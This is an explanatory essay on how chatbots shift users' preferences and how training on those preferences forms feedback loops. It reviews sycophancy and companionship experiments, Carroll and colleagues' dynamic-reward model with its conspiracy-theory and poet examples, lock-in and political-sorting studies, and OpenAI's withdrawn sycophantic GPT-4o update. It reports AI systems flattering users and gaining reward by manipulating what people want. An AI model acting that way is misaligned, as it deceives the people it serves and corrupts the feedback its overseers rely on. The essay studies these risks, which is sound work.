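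A shorter study at Google DeepMind found that people's views of what is acceptable can also shift. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a chatbot that had access to their earlier conversations or to information from a questionnaire about them, while others used one that had neither. By the end, participants were more likely to say it is acceptable to seek care or friendship from a chatbot. The largest change, 0.74 points on the survey's scale, was in their views on telling a chatbot intimate things.

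Personalisation was not the main cause. Participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days went on, at about the same rate in every group. The groups with personalised chatbots ended up slightly less approving of asking chatbots for advice than the group whose chatbot was not personalised. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of the overall change may have come from answering the same questions twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to hear.

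### When the chatbot always agrees

How a chatbot behaves may matter more than what it remembers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The dilemmas involved doing something possibly unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that automatic agreement could do some harm.

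Each week, participants said how inclined they were to take their problems to the chatbot and to close friends and family. Both the sycophantic and neutral groups preferred friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group on a 7-point scale. That group was also a little less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 points against 5.70), although it spent no less time with other people.

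It is unclear how much of this is a change in preferences. Before the study, the researchers asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, but each week they asked about the particular chatbot the person was using. If people simply prefer an agreeable chatbot to a neutral one, the gap could narrow without any change in how they feel about AI or their friends. The group without a chatbot can't settle this, because it didn't answer the weekly questions.

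In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three styles, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. Those who chose it said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This is evidence about what people wanted in 2026, but not about whether earlier chatbots had led them to want it.

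A third experiment gives better evidence that a chatbot's agreement changes what people expect of others. After one conversation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, 592 people imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. The sycophantic chatbot's users expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. The comparison is clean because both groups answered the same question about someone they already knew. But the effect was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues measured it straight after the chat.

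### Liking it less and wanting it more

People who come to want something after trying it may have learned that it is good, formed a habit, or been misled by the experience. An experiment on relationship-seeking AI comes closest to distinguishing these explanations, because it tracked how much people enjoyed the AI separately from how much they wanted more of it.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which the person talked to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

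At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions a little less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. Helpfulness ratings did not shift in this way.

This result is the most relevant to human feedback, because a score for how engaging a chatbot is resembles the ratings that developers collect. Using a style for a month changed how people rated it. People did not grow fonder of the warm style with use, contrary to what someone worried about feedback loops would expect. A developer who collects ratings after a single conversation will overestimate how much people will go on enjoying a warm chatbot.

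By contrast, people who had used the warm versions expressed a stronger intention at the end of the month to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used the cold ones. The difference was 5.8 points out of 100 after the researchers adjusted for people's starting levels. The warm versions' users also reported more sadness when conversations ended. Both effects were strongest for moderately warm versions, and the warmest version put some people off.

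Talking about emotional topics rather than politics raised the wish for companionship by a further 7.5 points. This fits the ChatGPT study, in which preferences shifted only when people were free to discuss personal matters. Having repeated conversations seems to matter too. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people talked to one of the versions only once, and a month later its warmth had made no significant difference to how much they wanted AI companionship. The researchers had not assigned people to the two trials at random, so this comparison is only suggestive.

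Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can keep wanting a drug that they enjoy less and less. If the participants had just learned that they enjoyed AI companionship, one would expect liking and wanting to rise together. Instead, the warm versions became less enjoyable but still left people wanting more companionship. About 23% of participants individually showed this worrying pattern, becoming sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern.

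That looks more like habit than learning, but it doesn't prove it. Long-married couples may feel less excitement than they used to and still be more attached to each other. Kirk and colleagues raise this comparison, and reply that participants also felt less understood by the AI over the month, which would be unexpected in a deepening relationship. On the other hand, much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access. Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and warm versions did not lead to significantly more goodbyes overall than cold ones.

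After a month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. We might also have hoped for some improvement if people had learned that the warm versions were good for them. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to the warm versions, but that benefit faded too.

### Learning, habit or distortion

All these changes concern AI itself: how people rate a style of conversation, whether they want to confide in a chatbot, and what they think is acceptable for others. None of these studies shows that chatbots have changed people's taste for lists or short answers, their political opinions, or what they want out of life. Such changes may still happen. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme. But on the evidence so far, developers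 have more reason to worry about ratings of warmth and companionship than about ratings of computer code.

Some of the change is probably learning, since people can be wrong about something they have never tried, and trying it is a reasonable way to find out. In Shi and colleagues' short experiments, people who had wanted a human but got an AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Their opinion of its support rose to about the level that people who chose AI had started with. People who talked to a stranger also felt less judged than they had expected.

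However, a chatbot can make the same good impression without deserving it. In the study of sycophancy, feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for about 59% of the sycophantic group's shift towards it as a source of advice. The researchers had instructed that chatbot to affirm people's views, so its agreement was poor evidence that it had understood their situation or that their plans were sensible. Some participants may have mistaken the agreement for understanding, while others may have known it was only flattery and enjoyed it anyway, and the researchers can't tell which from the questionnaires. The 59% figure is also less certain than the main result, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots but could not randomly assign whether they felt understood.

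After these experiments, researchers could tell participants how the chatbot had been set up to behave and what a month of use had done for other people, then ask again what they wanted. A preference based on a false impression should weaken. Researchers could also ask again after several weeks without the chatbot, when a habit would have had time to fade. None of these studies reports measuring preferences again in either way, so the rise from 32% to 43% in the ChatGPT study could mean that people found ChatGPT helpful to talk to, or just that they got used to talking to it over four weeks.

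## What happens when training follows current preferences

A developer who trains on current preferences doesn't need to know whether people confide in ChatGPT because it helped them or because they got used to it. Their current wish to confide in it counts in full either way. This makes the target fairly easy to estimate, but it also lets a system raise its score by changing what people want, if the new preferences are easier to satisfy than the old ones. Carroll and colleagues, who wrote the story of Alice and her assistant, built a mathematical model to work out when a system would score higher by doing this.

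### A model of people who can change

Researchers usually describe an AI system's choices with a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′, which may depend partly on chance. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the points that the step earns. The system tries to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns as many points as possible over a horizon of H steps.

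An MDP has only one reward function, which suits a board game but not a person who changes their mind. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a symbol, θ (theta), for everything about a person that affects how they judge the system, including their preferences, beliefs and mood. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) consists of:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set Θ of values that θ can take
- a set A of actions
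- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- a reward function R(s, a, s′; θ) for each value of θ.

The transition rule allows for AI influence, because the system's action can affect the person's next θ. Carroll and colleagues count a policy as influencing someone if θ is likely to develop differently under it than under a policy of doing nothing.

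In a DR-MDP, a person can give the same event different scores at different times, so the developer has to choose which θ counts. There are two natural ways to follow current preferences. *Real-time reward* scores each step by the standard that the person holds at that step:

real-time reward = sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

*Final reward* scores every step by the standard that the person holds at the end:

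final reward = sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H) over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

A person who presses a button after each reply gives something like real-time reward, and a person who rates the whole conversation afterwards gives something like final reward. A developer could also score everything by the person's initial standard, but that has problems too.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores an exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural state and +100 once influenced. For simplicity, doing nothing scores 0 in either state.

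| Steps | Never show | Always show, real-time reward | Always show, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | 0 | +100 | +300 |
| 10 | 0 | +800 | +1,000 |

Under real-time reward, Bob's original self judges only the first exposure, which gets a reward of −100. His influenced self judges every later exposure, and each gets +100. The total after H steps is 100 × (H − 2), so influencing him breaks even at the second step and produces a net gain from the third.

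Under final reward, his original objection doesn't count, because by the end he is a conspiracy theorist who approves of even the first exposure. Influencing him therefore yields more reward at a horizon of one step.

No policy is best by both of Bob's standards. In his natural state he would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while in his influenced state he would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing them. Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous.

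Bob's numbers may understate how much he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. He could score the first exposure at −10,000 instead, and influencing him would then take more than a hundred steps to produce a net gain. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influenced Bob could raise his numbers too. Each self would then have a reason to exaggerate to outweigh the other, with no obvious place to stop.

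Another of the paper's examples has the same mathematical structure as the conspiracy theory one, though the influence looks less sinister. An AI personal trainer nudges a tired person who would rather be left alone, until they become energetic and are glad of the nudging. Real-time reward again favours influence at any horizon longer than two steps, so a system trained this way would treat the two cases alike.

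Real-time reward can even favour influence that a person would reject in every state of mind. One of the paper's abstract examples can be illustrated with an app that can hype its users up. A calm user gives the app 5 points for leaving them alone and 0 for hyping them up. An excited user gives 25 and 20 points for the same actions. In either mood, they would rather be left alone. But over five steps, leaving a calm user alone earns only 25 points, while hyping them up for four steps and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85, because users give more points when excited. Adding up the scores assumes that a point means the same thing in both moods, which may well be false.

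### Long and short horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward will often favour influence if the horizon is long enough. Their theorem covers cases in which a person has two possible states of mind, nothing happens by chance, and some action the system can take permanently moves the person from their original state to the other. If the system can then sustain even a slightly higher average score than it ever could by leaving the person alone, every optimal policy will influence the person once the horizon is long enough.

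This is because the system loses points once, when it influences someone, and gains points at every later step. If it loses 10,000 points by changing someone's mind and then gains one extra point per step, it makes up the loss after 10,000 steps. Bob's case doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, since he recovers when the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is similar.

Shortening the system's planning horizon would only partly solve the problem. At the extreme, a *myopic* system considers only the immediate score of each action. It would not introduce Bob to conspiracy theories, because his first exposure would lower the score by 100. But if a friend had already won him over to them, the system would keep showing them to him, and he would stay that way.

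A myopic recommender can also do harm that a longer horizon would prevent. For example, users of a news site might enjoy a clickbait headline more than a sober one, but afterwards trust the site less and enjoy everything on it less. A myopic recommender chooses the clickbait every time a trusting user appears, because the loss of trust comes later and doesn't affect the score it is maximising. A recommender with a longer horizon would count that loss and choose the sober headline. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a recommender with a long horizon could also discover slower ways to influence users, such as getting them hooked.

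There may be no safe horizon length in between. In another made-up example from the paper, influence becomes worthwhile at a horizon of 6 steps and stops being worthwhile at 16, because its benefits wear off. A developer who tested the system at horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find nothing wrong.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. That length depends on what the system recommends next, so the system may not be myopic even though it picks one video at a time. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a predictor on the sessions that result from its recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will end up choosing videos as a system that plans ahead would. They add that real recommenders are messier.

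### Rewards for influence, side effects and loops

Researchers use the language of incentives and feedback loops for several things that are worth keeping apart.

Sometimes a system earns reward by changing people, as Bob's recommender does. If Bob kept his natural standard whatever he saw, every exposure would reduce the reward by 100, and the best policy would be to leave him alone. A useful test for this kind of influence is whether the system would still do the same thing if the person's standard stayed fixed.

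At other times the change is a side effect. If raters judge one answer at a time, a chatbot earns no extra reward when a podcaster who uses it starts to say "delve". Carroll and colleagues give the extreme case of a system rewarded for behaving as randomly as possible, which would also change people even though those changes wouldn't affect its score. They still call this an incentive for influence, because successful training reliably produces the change. Other researchers reserve the word "incentive" for influence that raises the score, and some have designed training methods that keep a system from learning that it can influence people. The designers hope that side effects are milder than deliberate influence, but one of these groups found in a simulated recommender that this isn't always true.

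Removing each model's reward for influencing people would not stop the feedback loop, because the loop extends across successive models. Even if a developer trained each model myopically, on honest ratings from people who each rate only one answer, the public's taste could still drift over ten generations of chatbots. A system can also manipulate people without a feedback loop, if no developer ever trains on the results.

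### When an echo drowns out experience

A feedback loop could weaken or reinforce itself. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) look for the conditions under which it ends in lock-in, where the whole population is stuck on a false belief.

The model has one chatbot and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. People combine their measurements with the chatbot's latest estimate, and the chatbot combines everyone's estimates into a new one. The chatbot gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's estimate a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting another's estimate as much as one's own. People's one mistake is to treat the chatbot as an independent source when it is partly repeating what they told it, so they count the same evidence again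 and again.

What happens next depends on a single quantity:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

N − 1 people each give the chatbot's confidence a weight of λ₂, and the chatbot gives theirs a weight of λ₁, so each round trip multiplies the original confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the repeated confidence shrinks with each round trip, and the measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the repeated confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the true value.

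With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this, but the weights may shrink as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of 5 million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the chatbot took a plain average of people's opinions, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the quantity would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves.

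The model is about factual beliefs, and a preference for friendly chatbots can't be correct or incorrect. But people have their own experience of whether a friendly chatbot is good for them. If AI repeats their preferences back to them strongly enough, that experience could stop affecting what they say they want.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play members of the public with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In each round, the simulated people consulted a supposedly expert "authority", played by the same model, that only summarized the group's own opinions. On all four topics tested, which included population decline and a court ruling on money in politics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the range.

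This shows that the process can occur in a simulation that uses language as well as in equations, but it gives little evidence of how likely the process is among real people. The instructions told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence. Because one model played everyone, the group may also have drifted towards the opinions that model tends to express.

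Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year through a third-party site. They picked out the concepts that people mentioned, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. If chatbots and users were reinforcing each other's ideas, the range of concepts should narrow, and narrow faster whenever a new version, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one.

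The results were mixed. Over the year, the range narrowed among people using GPT-4 but widened among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could examine, although for one of them the result was weak on most of the other measures. When the researchers compared each of the most active 1% of users with their own earlier self, all six measures pointed towards narrowing after version changes, but only two did so significantly, and neither was the main measure.

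Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not sure why the drops occurred. What people type into a chatbot shows which subjects they bring to it, which is quite different from what they value. A drop after a version change also doesn't show that the new version learned from preferences that earlier versions had influenced. The new version might instead have steered people towards fewer subjects or attracted different uses. To test whether it had learned from such preferences, researchers would have to vary the training data. For instance, a company could train one series of models on ratings from its own users and another on ratings from people who had never used its products, then compare how the two change over time.

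### Loops that don't need anyone to change their mind

Models can also drift because the mix of people using them changes. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which people choose chatbots that suit their politics, each chatbot learns from its own users, and people sort themselves further as the chatbots grow more different. This could happen without anyone's political views changing.

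Some evidence for the sorting comes from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers.

Törnberg and colleagues took pairs of identical models and trained one of each pair on simulated feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on the reverse. They asked both models 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ strongly. The two gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of the questions, depending on the type of model, and in every run the differences leaned in the expected political direction on average. Some of the disagreement may have come from randomness in training, which the researchers couldn't measure because they had no pairs trained on identical feedback, but randomness is less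 likely to explain the consistent political direction.

Mixing the audiences' feedback largely prevented the split. In a smaller test with one type of model, the two models disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, 16.9% when half the feedback came from the general population, and 3.8% when all of it did.

The researchers also simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four models. Small initial differences between the models grew when users were sensitive enough to politics and the models learned strongly enough from their users. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that it no longer went to the model each user had chosen, this divergence mostly disappeared.

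The 90/10 audiences were a stress test and are probably more lopsided than any real chatbot's audience. With gentler training, two of the model types disagreed on less than 4% of questions. Törnberg and colleagues also haven't tested whether people would notice the differences their training produced and choose accordingly.

The study gives developers a reason to interpret their own data carefully. If a company's users rate conservative answers a little higher every year, its chatbot may have persuaded them, or liberals may have left for a competitor. The ratings would look the same in both cases, but they would reflect AI-shaped preferences only in the first. The company could find out which happened by following the same users over time.

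Models also affect one another, because their outputs end up on the web and in other models' training data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies models trained partly on generated material that people have selected as the best. Earlier research had found that when a single model learns from its own outputs, more human selection brings it closer to what people want.

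When a model trains partly on another model's output, more selection can make it suit its own users less. Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators, using formulas in place of human judges. One set of simulated users liked warm colours and the other liked cool colours. The researchers then added more selected pictures to the warm-coloured model's training data. The extra pictures improved the model's score with its own users when no more than 30% of its generated training data came from the other model. They lowered the score when the share was larger, because the other model's data reflected its users' conflicting preferences.

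The paper also gives a small worked example in which selection that pushes a model in the right direction moves it in the wrong one. The calculation applies to a balance point where both models would stop changing, but with the example's numbers, repeated retraining would move the models away from that point. The image experiment is therefore better evidence.

The users' preferences were fixed throughout this research too. A developer could therefore collect ratings from people whom AI had never influenced and still train a model that drifts away from what they want, because another company's users had affected the rest of the data.

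### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

No company has published a full history of a feedback loop, but OpenAI has explained how one round of training on users' approval went wrong. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with better use of memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, each change had looked beneficial on its own.

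Current preferences also affected the decision to launch the model. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and usage with the figures for the old model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some expert testers thought this model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because of the good results from users. After the launch, users complained that the model fawned over them. People evidently liked its individual answers but disliked their cumulative effect, and both reactions were current preferences.

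OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That makes the episode more like the clickbait example than like Bob's, because flattery earned approval immediately and did its harm later. A flattering reply may also put readers in a better mood before they rate it, which would count as influence in a DR-MDP. But the update lasted only a few days, and neither explanation offers evidence that it changed what users wanted from a chatbot. The episode shows that training on approval can go badly wrong even with the preferences people already have.

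OpenAI said it would respond by giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which amounts to a longer horizon. This should help with qualities that people tire of. For example, in the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots became less engaging with use. But Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that a longer horizon could also reward influence that takes weeks to work. Alice's assistant, which soothed her until she stopped worrying about her diet, would score very well on long-term satisfaction.

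### Does the 2024 analysis fit today's training?

Carroll and colleagues matched the training methods of 2024 to the objectives in their model. They classed recommenders that plan ahead as optimizing real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. They judged that the usual training of chatbots on human feedback resembles both final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them, and myopic reward, because they judge one answer at a time.

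These matches depend on assumptions that the paper calls idealised: the system can tell a person's state of mind, different people change in the same ways, and the training covers a wide enough range of people and situations. Chatbot training in 2026 also differs from the paper's setup in other ways.

Paid raters do much of the judging, and they may be reading other people's conversations. Carroll and colleagues note that a system trained this way has a direct incentive to win over the rater, not the person in the conversation. Users are still at risk, because flattery or false confidence that works on raters will often work on users too.

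Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users remove the separation between the person who rates a reply and the person it affected. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues described training on such feedback throughout a conversation as conceivable, but not as a known common practice. In 2025, OpenAI was using these ratings as a reward signal. Training a model to maximise approval over a whole conversation is close to real-time reward, and the model can gain approval later in the conversation by influencing the user early on. OpenAI describes a process that scores responses to a prompt, which sounds closer to the myopic version.

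The biggest difference is that developers normally leave the reward model unchanged while it scores the main model. People have already given the judgements that went into it, so nothing the main model does during training can change them. The reward model also blends the judgements of many people at different times, which fits none of Carroll and colleagues' objectives neatly. They suggest treating such a blend as a single fixed standard, and warn that it could still favour undesirable influence. AI judges that apply written principles also don't depend on anyone's approval at the time.

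Real-time and final reward therefore describe recommenders and direct training on users' reactions better than they describe the rest of chatbot training. Where the reward model stays fixed, changed preferences can affect training only when the developer collects new ratings or rewrites its principles. Any feedback loop can therefore repeat more often at a company that updates its reward model with its own users' feedback every month than at one that does so every two years.

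## Training on preferences from before the influence

If updating a reward model less often slows a feedback loop, a developer could go further and never update it. It would keep the ratings it collected before some date, such as the launch of its first chatbot, and train every later model to satisfy the preferences in those ratings. The training target would then be an earlier baseline. The argument for this has three premises:

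1. A system cannot gain by changing a standard that is already fixed.
2. The earlier standard was not the system's product.
3. AI should follow a standard that it did not produce and cannot gain by changing.

Alice's case shows the appeal of training on preferences from before the influence. Her assistant soothed her worries about her health because she was easier to satisfy when content. If the developer had scored the assistant by the standard she held when she first asked for help, her later contentment would not have raised its score.

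### What a fixed standard prevents

Carroll and colleagues call this objective *initial reward*. It scores every step by the standard that the person holds at the start:

initial reward = sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀) over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

On one interpretation, a developer already does this whenever it builds a reward model and leaves it unchanged while training another model against it.

Nothing the system does can alter θ₀, so changing the person's standard does not in itself raise the score. But people's preferences also affect their behavior, which can affect the score. Suppose Alice chooses her own meals and her assistant's score depends on how well she eats. If she eats better when she is worried, the assistant can score higher by keeping her worried, perhaps by exaggerating the danger of a single burger. It would then be influencing her in order to preserve her original preference,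 and she might object to that as much as to the soothing.

A fixed standard also entrenches whatever preferences the developer recorded. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when his preferences are recorded, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to win him back if he ever loses interest. Carroll and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a developer builds a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie. The developer trains a reward model on his current preferences, then trains the chatbot against it in simulated conversations. If Charlie approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

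Asking Charlie again every few months might not help. By then the chatbot could have strengthened the old patterns, and he would sincerely say that he wanted more of the same.

### Derek the poet

Initial reward can also lead a system to change the preferences that the developer meant to protect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

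In the example, Derek scores each step of life as a poet at −10 once he is living it. Suppose that by his original standard, each of those steps scores +10 and carrying on as he is scores 0. Ten steps as a poet would then get the system 100 points under initial reward, while Derek would score the same steps at −100. The best policy under initial reward is to talk him into poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as the system runs. The policy would be the same if he hated it a hundred times as much, because his later scores aren't counted.

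The system is rewarded for the poetry, and the change in Derek's preferences is only a side effect. Carroll and colleagues think it is undesirable to keep someone permanently dissatisfied for a goal they no longer have. One could still defend the outcome, since Derek had said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy.

### Where the earlier standard came from

Whether a system influenced the earlier standard depends on when the standard was recorded and which system is meant. A company that recorded Charlie's preferences when he signed up would have a standard that its own chatbot had not influenced. But if he signed up in 2026, he might already have used other companies' chatbots for three years. The company could use ratings from 2019 instead, though they wouldn't include Charlie's.

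The claim that the preferences predate the AI's influence also stops being true once the developer updates the baseline, because ratings collected a year after launch come from people who have used the product for a year. The developer therefore has to choose between a standard that gets older and one that gradually takes in the influence it was meant to exclude.

A standard that predates the system may still be a bad one. Charlie's unhealthy patterns of thought, for example, didn't come from the chatbot. The earlier date is useful because it means the system didn't help shape the standard the developer judges it by. But it doesn't show that anyone should follow the standard once the person has given it up.

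### Do past desires still count?

Philosophers have discussed this mostly as a problem for the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) describes the objection that led Richard Brandt to abandon the theory. Suppose a man has wanted all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party. A week before the party, his taste changes permanently to easy listening. If all his desires count, no matter when he had them, his friends should play rock and roll because he wanted it for much longer, which seems wrong.

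Counting only what a person wants now doesn't work either. Someone might want to play pushpin, a children's game, today and then want poetry for the rest of his life, so giving him pushpin for ever wouldn't be good for him.

Heathwood's first solution counts a desire only if the person gets the thing while still wanting it. This gives the man easy listening at his party and poetry for most of his life. Past desires then carry no direct weight, but Heathwood points out that they are often decent evidence of what someone wants now or will want later. Similarly, ratings from 2023 still helped predict what people liked in 2025. A developer can use old ratings as evidence of current preferences without making the old ones its target.

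Parfit also distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not, and this distinction matters for ratings. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want to do so only if I still feel like it then. But Parfit imagines someone who wants for fifty years to help save Venice, pays regularly into a fund for the city, and wants it saved even if he later stops caring about it. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring. Does he still have a reason to pay?

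Most ratings are like the wish to swim. Someone who chose the longer of two answers in 2022 was not asking to get long answers in 2026 even if they had come to prefer short ones. Alice's request is more like the wish to save Venice. She told her assistant to refuse her future requests, so she plainly meant her wish to apply even if she later changed her mind.

Parfit thinks it matters how a person lost an unconditional desire. If the donor has decided that Venice isn't worth saving, he can reasonably ignore his old desire, because it rested on a judgement that he now rejects. If he merely lost interest, he might seem to have more reason to act on his old desire. But Parfit gives the example of someone who, from age 7 to 24, wanted above all to be a poet, and who has since lost the desire without thinking any less of poetry. Parfit says most of us would find it hard to believe that this person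 has a strong reason to write poems now. Derek is based on this person, who no longer wants to be a poet but doesn't hate being one.

The exception is a change that the person regards as a corruption. Parfit notes that many poets make worse and worse selections of their own work in successive editions. Someone who expects their judgement to decline in this way should give more weight to what they used to value. But they still believe what they used to believe, even if they care about it less, so their current judgement already supports the earlier standard. This doesn't help much with Alice in the second version of her story, because she is content and doesn't think anything has gone wrong.

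### The case for giving them weight

In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom argues that past desires count, and count for more the longer someone held them. He imagines two people who live for two hours each. One spends both hours wanting a certain wall to be yellow. The other wants it to be blue during the first hour and green during the second. Someone will paint the wall long after both have died, and no other desires are at stake. Bostrom says it should be yellow, because that would fully satisfy one person, who wanted yellow for 120 minutes, whereas blue or green would only half satisfy the other, who wanted each for 60.

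If someone spent 30 years wanting to confide only in people, and then six months preferring a chatbot, this rule would give the older desire 60 times the weight, other things being equal.

Bostrom also uses special relativity to argue against counting only a person's most recent desires. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first. How much a desire mattered would then depend on how fast you were travelling, and you could escape an obligation by travelling fast enough. This is a fair objection to a universal rule, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot's reply to a request, because all observers agree that the reply comes after the request.

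The wall also differs from a chatbot's answer in that both people are dead and won't have to look at it. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, describes a case with a living person. Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister was strongly against selling but is now mildly in favour. If only the strength of a preference matters, Tom should keep the house. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this counterintuitive, because it would frustrate the sister now for the sake of a preference she no longer has.

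It is surprisingly hard to find a principle that avoids this result. Valuing the satisfaction of a preference only for the pleasure it brings would rule out the sister's old preference, but it would also rule out a parent's wish for their daughters to be happy even if the parent never finds out.

There may be practical reasons to act on past wishes even if they don't matter in themselves. A commenter on *What We Owe the Past*, a forum post about earlier generations, suggests that societies probably run more smoothly when people can expect others to make some effort to honour their wishes after they die. Similarly, Alice might want an assistant that keeps to her instructions when she is tempted, and she can't have one if it drops every instruction as soon as she tells it to. This is a reason to let people make binding requests on purpose, but it doesn't justify treating everybody's old ratings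 as binding.

### Advance directives

The conflict between an earlier and a later self arises in medicine with advance directives, in which people say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and finds the thought of living with dementia degrading. She records that nobody should prolong her life if she develops it. She later develops dementia and forgets her objection, but she enjoys gardening and music and seems to have every reason to go on living.

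The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that her directive should prevail. He distinguished *experiential* interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from *critical* interests, in having what one values become a reality. Giving dolls to an adult who loved them as a child is pointless, because the interest was in an enjoyment that has gone. But it makes sense to look after a dead sailor's wooden boat for his sake. In Dworkin's view, the woman's wish to avoid the indignity of dementia is still her interest, even though she no longer understands it. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he also thought that following such a directive was kind, since it would be cruel to make someone live out a chapter of life that conflicts with their critical interests.

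The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She argued that treatment decisions can affect only the present and the future, so doctors should do what is best for the patient now. She also argued that dementia can change someone's psychology so much that the patient is no longer the person who signed the directive, and that one person has no right to decide another's treatment. In slides titled *Advance Care Planning*, she adds that people are bad at predicting their quality of life with dementia.

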